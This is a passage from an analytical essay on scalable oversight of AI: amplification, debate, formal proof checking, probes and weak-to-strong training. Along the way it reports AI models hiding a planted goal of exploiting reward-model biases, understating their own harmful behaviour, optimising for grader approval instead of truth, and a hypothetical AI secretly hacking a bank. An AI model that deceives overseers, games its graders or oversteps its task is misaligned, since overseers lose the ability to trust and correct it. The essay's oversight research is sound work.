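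**Developers can train a model to report its inner states.** Interviewers can help a nurse remember what she noticed, but they have no independent record of her thoughts to correct her with. With a model, developers can compare some of its reports with measurements of its inner states and reward the accurate ones. This makes more information accessible in Christiano's sense, provided the training carries over to states that nobody has measured.

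**A model's knowledge may exceed any person's.** Human experts learn a skill within one lifetime, and other experts can usually check their work or add what they left out. Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess model on positions from ten million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 2,700 years to play. When Poplin's network first predicted patients' sex from images of their retinas, no doctor could have explained how. Asking more copies of the same model wouldn't help the way asking more surgeons does, because each copy has learned the same things.

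**A model may have an incentive to misreport.** People do too, and some of the laser builders kept secrets on purpose. But a model's training can reward false reports if they please whoever gives the reward. Blandfort and Pawar found that models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below the rates they estimated for AI agents in general. This could be a habit from training rather than an attempt to deceive, but it misleads an overseer either way.

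In a more deliberate case, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit the biases of the automated systems that score models during training. The model was reluctant to reveal this when asked directly, but the researchers found signs of it in the model's internal activity. They knew what to look for because they had planted the goal themselves, whereas the overseer of an ordinary model would not know whether there was anything to find.

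## Can amplification manage without skills that do not break into steps?

Suppose a tree of people has to translate a French novel, and nobody in the tree may see a whole sentence. Several of them speak excellent French, but it does them little good. The computer scientist Wei Dai used translation to argue that amplification must lose some of the abilities of the people it relies on. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

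1. Years of practice store a translator's skill in the connections of the brain.
2. The translator can't inspect those connections. The skill works only on the kind of text it came from, which is whole sentences in context.
3. Splitting up the work means that each person sees only a fragment.
4. Nobody in the tree can therefore use the skill, and the tree translates worse than one of its own members would alone.

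Research on grammar and chess supports the first two premises. The third depends on the size of the fragments. A translator can use nearly all of their skill on a full page but almost none on a single word. The French word *avocat*, for example, can mean "lawyer" or "avocado". Someone who sees only that word could work out its meaning by asking whether the rest of the sentence mentions a court or a meal. It is much harder to think of questions that would recover the tone of a novel.

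Christiano calls limits of this kind obstructions. A policy is any rule for turning what a system observes into what it does. An obstruction divides all policies into a lower and a higher group, so that amplifying a policy from the lower group never gives one as good as any in the higher group. In his example, a person's brain contains a random function that gives 0 or 1 for every string of bits. The only way to find a value is to read the person the string, one bit per second. If each person works for an hour, no tree can find the value for a string of 3,601 bits, because hearing part of the string reveals nothing about its value. This is an extreme case of the translation argument. French is much easier, because it has regularities that people can find from outside, as linguists do.

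### Why show people so little?

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* distinguishes two versions of amplification. Under high-bandwidth oversight, each person has between 15 minutes and a day and can look at as much of the problem as time allows. Under low-bandwidth oversight, each person can read only inputs from a limited set, such as a few words, and passes everything else along unread.

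The limit is for security. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a series of messages that makes a person stop cooperating. For example, a clever argument might persuade someone to sabotage the work, and it would persuade ten copies of that person too. Christiano hopes to prevent this by giving people only questions that are too simple to contain an attack.

His estimate of how simple is a guess based on how much testing is practical. One person writing a test question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people produce two million. Christiano expects people who are trying to write attacks to find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. So it seems feasible to check the equivalent of 100 million (10⁸) random questions. He feels "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions containing no attack and "pretty unsafe"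 with 10³⁰, and doesn't know where between them attacks would start to appear. These numbers allow very little information:

| What a person could see | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |

If the possible inputs are few enough to list, developers could record a person's response to each one and use this lookup table instead of the person. At 30 seconds each, 10⁸ responses would take about 400 working years, so a few hundred people could finish in a year or two. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* concludes that anyone who doubts that a task could be done by consulting such a table any number of times should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could do it.

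Chess shows how severe this is. Chassy and colleagues cite an estimate by de Groot and others that a position from a master game contains at most 50 bits of information. That allows about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, positions, ten million times too many for the smaller set. Other upper limits are higher. The computer scientist John Tromp describes a game in which one player works out the other's position by asking multiple-choice questions, and two rounds took 75.7 and 82.6 bits. Balkenhol (1994) needed 79 bits on average with a fixed method of questioning. These figures are consistent with the estimate of 50 because an imperfect questioner always uses more bits than necessary.

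A person limited to 10⁸ inputs can receive about 27 bits, which is roughly half of a board position if a position takes 50 bits to describe, and a third if it takes 79. So no one in the tree could see the whole board, and a master's ability to judge a position at a glance would be useless. The larger set of inputs would be big enough to include whole boards, but Christiano doesn't trust it.

His argument for why splitting makes questions safer also explains why it destroys skill. He defines the complexity of a question Q as

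k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q)

where µ(Q) is the probability that a certain random procedure produces Q. Half the time, this procedure generates a larger question and then picks one of its subquestions at random. If every question has 16 subquestions, the procedure picks a particular one with probability ½ × 1/16 = 1/32. The subquestion is sure to be simpler than its parent only if more than 32 equally likely parents could have led to it, so it has to leave out at least log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information about the parent. For example, "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu. Each split must therefore discard context, which is exactly what the translator needs. Christiano thinks this definition of complexity is wrong in detail, and later said that the splitting procedure he had in mind can't work by itself. But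 any method that protects people by hiding context from them is likely to have the same cost.

### Learning French again

Christiano accepts that the tree will lose the translator's skill but proposes splitting the tasks anyway. After enough rounds, the tree may have no knowledge of French and only recommend a dictionary.

He thinks this may not matter, because French is knowledge about the world, which a system can learn from data and which amplification was never expected to supply without data. The tree needs a good general method for learning, which it could apply to French books and their English translations, or use to decide when to trust a human translator. The important question is whether HCH, the imagined endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves, can still become arbitrarily capable without the lost skill. If it can, Christiano says, the tree is universal, and people's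 answers to the simplest questions form a "core" of reasoning from which everything else could be rebuilt.

He argues that if people can reason universally at all, a core of some size must exist, since it could consist of every question a person can put into words in a lifetime. This does not show that a core of 10⁸ questions or fewer exists. The reply also works better for French, which has a huge amount of translated text, than for the nurse who noticed that a baby looked wrong. A tree could learn her skill from data only if somebody had recorded what such babies looked like, and the charts did not include that.

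Dai's more serious worry, beyond poor translation, was that understanding what a person wants, and helping them without taking control from them, might be another skill that works only on whole situations. A tree that received requests in small pieces might take them too literally. Learning helpfulness from people outside the tree would bring the problem back, because long conversations might expose those people to attacks and short ones would leave out too much.

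Christiano replied that a misunderstanding is different from a betrayal. Dai's example was an AI system that, when asked to make money, secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that the user would object. Christiano considered this a failure of competence that a reasonable system could avoid, and he thought a system that keeps asking for correction would recover from most such failures. His distinction is sound, but it depends on the tree recognising when it should ask, and that ability may be part of the skill that splitting the task removes.

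### Arguing a cat down to pixels

Christiano has argued that people can recognise a cat in a photograph in pieces, although the task seems as hard to split as translation. His evidence is a game that Geoffrey Irving inspired, in which two debaters see a photograph that the judge can't see. One says that it shows a cat because the animal has pointed ears. To defend that, the debater says that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background, and then makes simpler claims about parts of those lines. If the debaters come to disagree about one pixel, the judge may look at it. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily, and that amplification could follow the same tree of claims upwards from the pixels to the cat.

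*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which each debater may reveal only one pixel. Suppose Alice honestly says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. Bob must keep inventing details that fit his earlier ones, until he and Alice disagree about a pixel that she can reveal. If Bob doesn't use his own pixel to refute one of her claims, he in effect concedes it. In informal games, lying was extremely difficult for players who knew how to play.

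An automated version of the experiment used handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. One player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Honest player wins, liar may change the lie | Honest player wins, liar must choose one lie at the start |
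|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

A later experiment, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, added a comparison the first lacked, a single adviser who picks an answer and shows the judge the best evidence for it. When the judge had learned only from random evidence, a more capable adviser was better at misleading it, while debate's results held steady. But debate did little better than averaging the judge's verdicts over many random selections from the image. When the judge could learn from the kind of evidence it would receive, debate did about as well as the single adviser. So the benefit in the first experiment may have come from making a naive judge harder to fool rather than from breaking a hard judgement into easy ones.

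People who play the game with photographs also find that a single pixel can't settle some disagreements. Someone who played several games reported that one pixel couldn't show whether an animal had whiskers. Players could also agree on the colour of a dark patch but disagree about whether it was a nose or chest fur. The judge then has to know what cats and dogs look like.

The game shows that a person can often check a claim about a whole image in small steps. It doesn't show that a tree could make the claim without help, because the debaters saw the entire photograph and used ordinary vision to choose which features to argue about. People who each saw only six pixels would have to work out for themselves which of the photograph's many lines were ears.

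### Ideas that arrive whole

Finding an answer can be much harder than checking one. Alex Zhu's objection in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* concerns the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced nearly 3,900 results, often without being able to say where they came from. A friend once gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is anywhere from 50 to 500. The numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right, and the puzzle is to find n and x.

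The two totals are equal when

x² = n(n + 1)/2

Anyone can check that n = 288 and x = 204 is a solution, since both sides are 41,616. A tree could also find it without any insight, by having 451 people each try one value of n. But Ramanujan answered at once with a continued fraction that gave every solution for streets of any length. The continued fraction for √2 does this. Its fractions include 3/2, 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408, which are the values of (2n + 1)/2x for the first four solutions. Ramanujan said he had known immediately that the answer was a continued fraction, and had asked himself which one.

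Zhu accepts that people can verify Ramanujan's results by breaking them into steps, but sees no reason to think that steps could reproduce the intuition that suggested them. If so, a tree couldn't keep up with an AI system that found theorems as Ramanujan did. Dai guessed that the tree would have to work out the system's method and then use it, which might take far more effort than running the system. Christiano answers that the tree can use an intuition that has proved reliable, and has to understand more only when the intuition also produces claims that nobody can check, because a system might be truthful only where others can catch its falsehoods.

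According to Rafael Harth's *Intuition*, all thinking is like Ramanujan's, because people never observe how their brains produce a thought. Most adults just know that 8 × 5 is 40, and a chess master just sees that a position is promising. Harth calls these indivisible operations cognitive primitives. Splitting a task can combine a person's primitives in new ways but can't divide them. People usually develop new ones through long experience, perhaps thousands of hours, and no one in the tree has that much time. So the tree can start with an expert's primitives but can't add much to them.

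This is true of the people but matters less for the model. The next person can use any answer the model learned in the last round of training as a primitive. But the tree could already work out that answer slowly, so the new primitive makes the tree faster but doesn't give it the kind of insight it lacked. Whether that is enough depends on whether a few ordinary primitives can replace all the others, given enough steps. They can for multiplication, but nobody knows whether they can for inventing mathematics.

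A commentator who writes as Vaniver raised a related problem about memory. A scientist may need a week to absorb what others have found about a hard question before adding anything, so if each scientist works for only a week, none will have time to contribute. Christiano replied that no one person needs to absorb it all. If a theory says that the world satisfies conditions A and B, one person can be responsible for A and another for B. He added that the enormous waste in such a tree of subtasks doesn't matter because developers never run the whole tree, only the small part that each round of training needs. He asked for an example of knowledge that people couldn't divide this way, and maintained that they can divide anything they can write formally.

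In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, uses calculus as an example. He imagines people who each work for a single day, starting with arithmetic and able to learn algebra by evening. He asks how they could together invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. An everyday comparison such as acceleration can explain what a second derivative is, but Yudkowsky doubts that any comparison would let someone without calculus use the method in a design, let alone invent it.

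Formal rules answer part of this, because a person can follow the rules for differentiating an expression without knowing what a derivative is, so a tree could carry out the calculations. Inventing the method is harder, and Christiano suggested doing an experiment on that. Yudkowsky's deeper concern is that a tree might succeed without anyone in it understanding the work. English speakers who follow written rules for answering questions in Chinese can produce good Chinese without being able to express their own opinions in it. In the same way, well-meaning people following small rules might build something harmful without noticing. Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, and that amplification works only if it can improve ability without introducing a search for something that people don't want.

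### Knowing enough to notice harm

Christiano's definition of ascription universality bears on what the tree has to understand. An overseer dominates a model when an onlooker who learned both sets of beliefs would always rely on the overseer's. No fixed overseer can dominate every possible computation, so *Towards formalizing universality* defines the property for a family of question-answering systems, one for each computation C. The family is ascription universal if the system for C always dominates whatever beliefs an outsider could reasonably attribute to C.

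This is a demanding standard. Suppose C searches through simple programs for one that labels photographs correctly, then applies it to new photographs. An onlooker would expect the program to be right again because it has worked before. The overseer therefore can't ignore it just because no one understands it, and has to be able to work out everything it implies about the new photograph. When the program reasons from a set of rules, the tree can often do this by following the same reasoning on past cases, checking how well the rules explain them, and then applying the rules itself.

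Low-bandwidth oversight fails this test almost by definition, because an onlooker who can read a whole French page can learn things about it that people limited to a few words cannot. *Towards formalizing universality* suggests judging low-bandwidth oversight from the viewpoint of an onlooker with the same limits, but notes that this risks assuming what it should prove. Somebody still has to decide whether that limited viewpoint is good enough for safety.

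A weaker demand would be that the overseer know enough to notice when a model is doing harm. Suppose a model translates a contract. The overseer needn't know why one French phrase sounds better than another, but does need to find out if the model has information that its translation favours one party. Christiano argues that a harmful process has to reason about how to get round its overseers, and that following this reasoning may be easier to split into steps than reproducing everything the process can do. This seems the most promising reply to Dai's argument, because the tree could do without most skills. The tree must still recognise harm from small pieces, though, and some harm, such as a misleading emphasis, may be visible only in the whole.

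The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, now works on a similarly limited goal. Its researchers want to use a trained model's inner structure to estimate how often it will do something unacceptable, without testing it on samples. Such an estimate would not require a person to share the model's knowledge, or even to understand it.

### A proof that computers checked and people do not yet understand

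In mathematics, people no longer need to understand a proof to be sure it is correct. The Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture since 1859, concerns a function that determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge gave no ordinary written version because it would have been more than 250,000 pages long.

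The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran four checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). All 175,187 files compiled. The results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether each step is valid, accepted every file when Rubinstein ran it again. A second, independently written kernel accepted all of the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results the proof relies on. Torres reports that the Lean community also certified the proof within a day.

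People still had to judge whether the formal statement at the top matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. They could do this because the statement is short and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal version long before there was a proof to fit it to. People have been slower to understand the proof. Rubinstein's own guide to it had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove.

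As with Ramanujan's intuitions, people can check this proof without knowing how Alpöge and Claude found it, and no checker needs to follow the whole argument. Amplification could in principle do the same checking with people. At ten seconds a line, reading 17 million lines would take about 24 working years, which a large tree of people could finish in a week. Debate would need far fewer people. Irving and colleagues imagine two AI systems disagreeing about a proof thousands of pages long. One names the first mistaken step, the other defends it, and they continue until the judge has only a single inference to check. For example, the judge can see that if every forgetful functor has one left adjoint, and the free functor is that adjoint, then there is only one free functor, without knowing what any of these words mean.

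This carries over only partly to other subjects. Computer programs come closest, because people can state formally what a program should do. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, has begun work on a framework for verifying high-performance software. But Yudkowsky points out that proving a program does one thing doesn't prove it does nothing else. A program that solves a Rubik's Cube might also make the computer's memory send out mobile phone signals. This problem doesn't arise for a mathematician, who wants only to know that the theorem is true. To rule out unwanted effects, a programmer would have to think of every one and forbid it in the specification.

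Medicine and transit planning also lack the formal statement. "This baby is becoming infected" does not follow from a list of signs by fixed rules, and each sign makes it only somewhat more likely. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people judge such arguments poorly, and suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point. This would give the judge something to check, but the judge would still need to know how much a slightly swollen belly matters when a baby is also unusually sleepy.

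### Tests with people and language models

In 2020 Ought tested whether people could judge an argument without seeing all of it. It wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, and showed each participant one step without the review or the other steps. Participants caught some false claims because a step looked implausible. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method unreliable even for arguments with only a few steps. Even a short step can be impossible to check if judging it depends on things the reader hasn't seen.

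In work published in 2021, researchers at OpenAI tested splitting on a task that takes a lot of tacit skill, summarising novels. Their model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, and so on up to the whole book, so that people could judge each stage without reading the full text. Readers who knew the books rated only about one summary in 20 as highly as an average summary written by a person. Many read more like lists of events than accounts of a story, which is the kind of loss the translation argument predicts.

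Breaking tasks into steps has done better on questions with definite answers. In 2023 Ought's researchers used language models to answer questions about scientific papers. They broke each question into steps, looked for the step that went wrong and refined it. The share of correct descriptions of the placebo in a medical trial rose from 25% to 65%. Anthropic researchers reported the same year that models gave a more faithful account of their reasoning when they answered subquestions separately, without seeing the rest of the problem. Answering this way was usually less accurate than reasoning through the problem in one go, but more accurate than answering without any reasoning.

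The longest chain of separate steps came in 2025, when researchers at Cognizant, a technology company, used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, several fresh copies of the model were given the current arrangement and voted on what to do, and the whole solution contained no mistakes. This shows that splitting and voting can control errors over a very long task. But the puzzle has a simple rule for every move, so the researchers knew how to split it before they began, as Christiano and colleagues did with their five computing tasks. If any arrangement could come up, even these moves would not fit within Christiano's safer limit, since 20 discs on three pegs allow 3²⁰ arrangements, about 3.5 billion.

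## How can an overseer use knowledge that comes without reasons?

Researchers can split the Towers of Hanoi into steps, but there are many judgements that nobody knows how to split this way. An overseer can still accept such a judgement whole, learn the skill from examples, train the model to explain itself, examine the model's internals, or have another model argue against the judgement.

### Leaving the judgement whole

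A tree of people can include one step in which an expert, or a model that copies the expert, sees the whole case and gives a verdict. This works when the expert has a good record and had the chance to learn from quick, clear feedback. AI safety research offers little such feedback, because years may pass before anyone knows whether a proposed project was worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much experienced researchers agree about such proposals and whether AI models can match them.

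Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and four researchers scored each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair. Random guessing would match 50% of the time.

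| How sure the researcher felt | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly | 56% | 46% |
| Moderately | 49% | 42% |
| Strongly | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Only the researchers who still felt sure after discussion agreed with their colleagues clearly more often than chance. There were only 65 comparisons, so their true rate of agreement could be from about 57% to 79%. The result suggests that an overseer should at least ask experts how sure they are and set aside the doubtful verdicts, which were the majority here.

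Recordings of the discussions show why researchers disagreed. In 37% of cases, someone had misread the proposal or didn't know of earlier work, or the text or the question was unclear. In another 23%, they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and ease differently. Better information could settle most disagreements of the first kind, but the other two are closer to differences in intuition.

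For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher felt strongly about and scored at least two points apart. Other researchers preferred the same proposal in an estimated 77% of these 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so in 60%. None of the other models, which included Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did clearly better than guessing. Guessing on 92 pairs will usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so the test can't rank the models, but none of them came close to the researchers' rate.

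Some of the gap has little to do with taste. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same question, models focused on how well each answered it, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions but, by subtraction, on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models scored 17 points higher on those 18 pairs.

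Examples of the researchers' judgements helped some models but not others. The models' written justifications often relied on crude shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. This is a bad sign for amplification, which depends on models learning from judgements that people can't explain.

A commenter on the online summary of *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models could not search the web. Both may have performed below their best. The labels are also researchers' opinions of the proposals, not results of the research. If all ten researchers share a mistake, a model that copies it will score well. An overseer who uses a judgement whole, without breaking it into steps, also keeps any mistakes in it.

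*IdeaTaste* (2026) has a similar weakness. It compares proposals that language models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, six models chose the tasks and methods that researchers were working on but rarely the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers didn't know which proposals came from AI. In their ratings, the AI proposals trailed the human ones most on expected success, and scored lowest when no human paper shared the idea. *IdeaTaste* concludes that these unshared ideas were weak rather than missed opportunities. That may be right, but reviewers from the same field are the most likely to miss an opportunity that their field has overlooked.

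### Learning the skill from examples

An overseer who can't get reasons from a model might acquire its judgement the way an apprentice does. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, suits an experiment on this because it learned entirely by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts had nevertheless appeared in its inner activity during training. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have:

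1. They took a position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered. They then looked for a pattern in its activity that was stronger throughout the preferred line.
2. They taught each candidate concept to another AI program by showing it example positions, and kept the concept only if the program got better at playing positions of that kind.
3. They compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters, and kept concepts that carried information found only in AlphaZero's games.
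4. They picked positions whose best continuation depended on the concept, and used them to teach four of the world's top grandmasters.

In mathematical terms, a concept is a list of numbers v, one for each unit in a layer of the network. Let z⁺ be the layer's activity at some move in the preferred line and z⁻ its activity at the same point in a worse line. The method finds the v with the smallest total size for which

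v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every move. Keeping the total small forces most of the numbers to zero, so that v contains one idea and little else. For a plan that works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality points the other way.

In one example, White has a queen and rooks aimed at a weakened king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify.

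The grandmasters first tried to solve such positions without help, then studied AlphaZero's moves in others. Afterwards they seemed better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose, and their comments suggested they understood its plans. They therefore seem to have learned something from AlphaZero that nobody had put into words. The experiment had only four players, so it can't show how much a typical grandmaster would gain. The players might also have picked up a general feel for AlphaZero's style, such as patience in a winning attack, without learning the particular concept.

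Evidence from Go covers far more people. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, who found that human players improved after superhuman programs appeared, partly by breaking with traditional strategies. The players could mostly study only the programs' moves, not the reasons for them. Some of the improvement could have come from memorising good moves, but a memorised move helps only a player who can tell when it applies.

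In both games, teachers can check what their pupils have learned because engines can score every move. But someone who learns from a model that plans transit systems might pick up its mistakes along with its skill, and nothing would reveal the mistakes for years. Teaching also takes time, so if a model knows many thousands of things that people don't, overseers can learn only a few of them.

### Training the model to report

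It would be quicker if the model simply said what it knew. Christiano argues that asking and rewarding good answers may not achieve this. Suppose developers score each answer y to a question x with a loss L(x, y), where lower is better. For questions they can check, the loss is low when the answer is true. For the others, it is low when the answer sounds plausible and fits the model's other answers. They hope to get a model that works out what it believes and puts this into words. But they could equally get one that always gives the answer

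y = the answer for which L(x, y) is smallest

Christiano calls this the instrumental policy. In effect, the model replaces the question "Is Alice happy?" with "Which answer about Alice will get the best score?" If it predicts the scores correctly, no other policy can score higher, because it always picks the best-scoring answer. An honest model can at best match it, and will score lower whenever the truth sounds a little wrong to the person scoring.

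Christiano suspects that honesty is more complex to learn than the instrumental policy, so simplicity probably won't lead training to favour the honest model. The honest model needs extra machinery to translate its inner picture of Alice into words. The instrumental policy needs only the substitution, since a capable model already knows a lot about people and what they find convincing. A weak model knows less about how its answers are scored, and may do better by reporting its own estimates. Christiano is somewhat hopeful that developers could exploit this by using each version of a model to help check the next, but he doesn't see an obvious way to do it.

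The argument matters most when people need the unreported knowledge to make good decisions. Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision using quick tests of what it can measure. It would erode what it couldn't measure, such as customer goodwill and code quality, and its rivals would overtake it.

Some behaviour of current models resembles the instrumental policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, and it concerns how the model does tasks, not how it reports its knowledge. But a model that has learned to aim for high ratings on other tasks will probably do the same when asked to describe what it knows.

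### Judging hypotheses instead of answers

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, described a different approach called imitative generalisation in 2021, building on an idea of Christiano's. Developers have some cases with known answers and want answers to other cases, which people can't label. Normally they would train a network on the known cases and hope that it generalises well. Barnes proposes that they instead search for a written text z, full of hypotheses about the world, that makes this sum as large as possible:

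log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P stands for a person's own probabilities. The first term is how plausible the person finds the text, and the rest is how well someone who has read it predicts the known answers y from the cases x. People then use the best text to answer the new questions, and a model learns to imitate them.

For example, suppose every photograph of a husky in a collection shows snow. The hypothesis "snow means husky" might give the right label a probability of 0.90 in each of 200 photographs, while "a curled tail and pointed ears mean husky" gives it only 0.88. The snow hypothesis then fits the data about 90 times better, since (0.90/0.88)²⁰⁰ is about 90. But a person who starts out thinking the snow hypothesis is 1,000 times less plausible will still choose the one about tails and ears. A network trained only on the labels might have learned to rely on snow.

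Delavari and colleagues did something like this by hand when they turned a network's skill with retinal images into written differences that people could learn. Cho and colleagues did much the same with the steps that GPT-4o extracted from tutors' replies. These studies suggest that the approach can work for knowledge short enough to write on a page.

Short texts leave a lot out, though. The criteria that Spangher and colleagues collected missed much of what readers liked in short stories. A text that held everything a large model has learned might be millions of words long, and nobody could read it before answering. Barnes suggested using amplification or debate to help people consult it. That would help with a long list of separate facts, but the original problem would return for a hypothesis whose force depends on thousands of others.

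Language models are not yet good at writing such hypotheses unaided. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) scored explanations of chess moves by whether the idea in them carried over to new positions. Leading models did surprisingly badly, because they often described surface features of the board. Having the same models look for properties that appear after one move but not after another nearly tripled the average score. Models can produce a justification for any move, but few of these justifications carry over to new positions, so *AI Finds A Way* is too optimistic in claiming that models can now justify their actions in English.

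### Reading the answer from inside

If a model represents the truth of a statement somewhere in its activity, an overseer might read it there without asking. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do this without any labelled examples. They gave a language model each statement twice, once marked true and once marked false, and looked for a direction in its activity that turned the two versions into probabilities p₁ and p₂. They chose the direction that made this loss as small as possible:

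(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first part makes the probabilities of a statement and its denial add up to 1, as they should. The second part rules out assigning 0.5 to both. On average, the method was about four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly, and it stayed accurate when the researchers prompted the models to give wrong answers.

But in 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any feature that divides statements into two groups, not just truth, can satisfy the same conditions. When they added either "banana" or "shed" to each question, the method often sorted the questions by the added word. An overseer who wants to know what a model believes might instead read what the model thinks a typical person believes, which is close to the instrumental policy.

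Later researchers mostly train such detectors on examples whose answers they know. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built a detector for deception in a version of Meta's Llama model. It caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies in their tests while raising false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones. The researchers still considered it too weak to be a robust defence. At those rates, if one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, only about one alarm in 11 would be real.

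Such a detector might warn an overseer that a model is hiding something, but it doesn't give the model's reasons. The labelled examples also come from cases that people already understand, and the activity that goes with a lie about a date may differ from the activity that goes with a misleading emphasis in a contract. Experiments in 2026 that trained models to report on their own artificial neurons have the same limit, because somebody has to measure the right answer before training can reward it.

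### Letting a strong model go beyond its teacher

A person who teaches by giving verdicts may get back better verdicts than they gave. Researchers at OpenAI studied this in 2023 under the name weak-to-strong generalisation. Since nobody can yet supervise a model far beyond human ability, they let a small model stand in for the person and a larger one for the advanced system. The small model labelled examples, with plenty of mistakes, and the large model trained on those labels. They measured how much of the difference between the models the training recovered:

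recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the large model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 84% and the best possible score is 90%, the student has recovered 24 of the 30 points between the teacher's score and the best possible one, or 80% of the gap. GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap on typical language tasks when its teacher was a model of about GPT-2's ability and the training method encouraged it to stick to its own confident answers. On the task most like real oversight, predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, simple training recovered only about 10%.

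The hope is that the strong model already knows how to do the task and needs only a hint about which task it is. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues removed the teacher. They had models label examples so that the labels were consistent with each other and each could be predicted from the rest, then trained the models on their own labels. This did as well as training on correct labels for checking mathematical solutions and judging whether answers were true. It failed for a preference the models had no reason to expect, such as liking poems that mention the sun.

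In 2026 Wen and another group at Anthropic had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods. The agents could tell when they had succeeded because the researchers held the correct labels. An overseer of a model with more knowledge than any person has no such labels, and the model might learn to copy human mistakes. A large model tends not to learn a small model's mistakes, because they resemble noise. Human mistakes are much easier for a language model to predict, because it was trained on so much human writing.

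Even when the method works, it gives the overseer a better verdict but no reasons. That may be enough for choosing between two designs, but it is little help in checking whether the model has left something out.

### Debating a hunch

Debate might bring out the reasons, since each side gains by exposing flaws in the other's argument. It worked in the image game because a debater who saw a cat could point to its ears, then to a line, then to a pixel. But a model that has learned its answer from millions of examples may have no such evidence to point to.

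Suppose an AI debater correctly says that a retina belongs to a man, based on thousands of faint cues in the photograph. When the judge asks for a reason, the debater can cite the number of junctions between blood vessels, but that cue is weak evidence by itself, and the opponent can cite another that points to a woman. Both describe their cues accurately, so the judge has to know how much each cue counts, and the debater has this information only as weights in its network. It could cite its past record instead, but then the judge would be relying on the record and the debate would add nothing.

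An honest debater can have the same trouble when attacking a bad argument. Barnes and Christiano described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater offers an argument with, say, 100 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater is sure the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step. If the rules require the honest debater to name that step, the dishonest debater wins.

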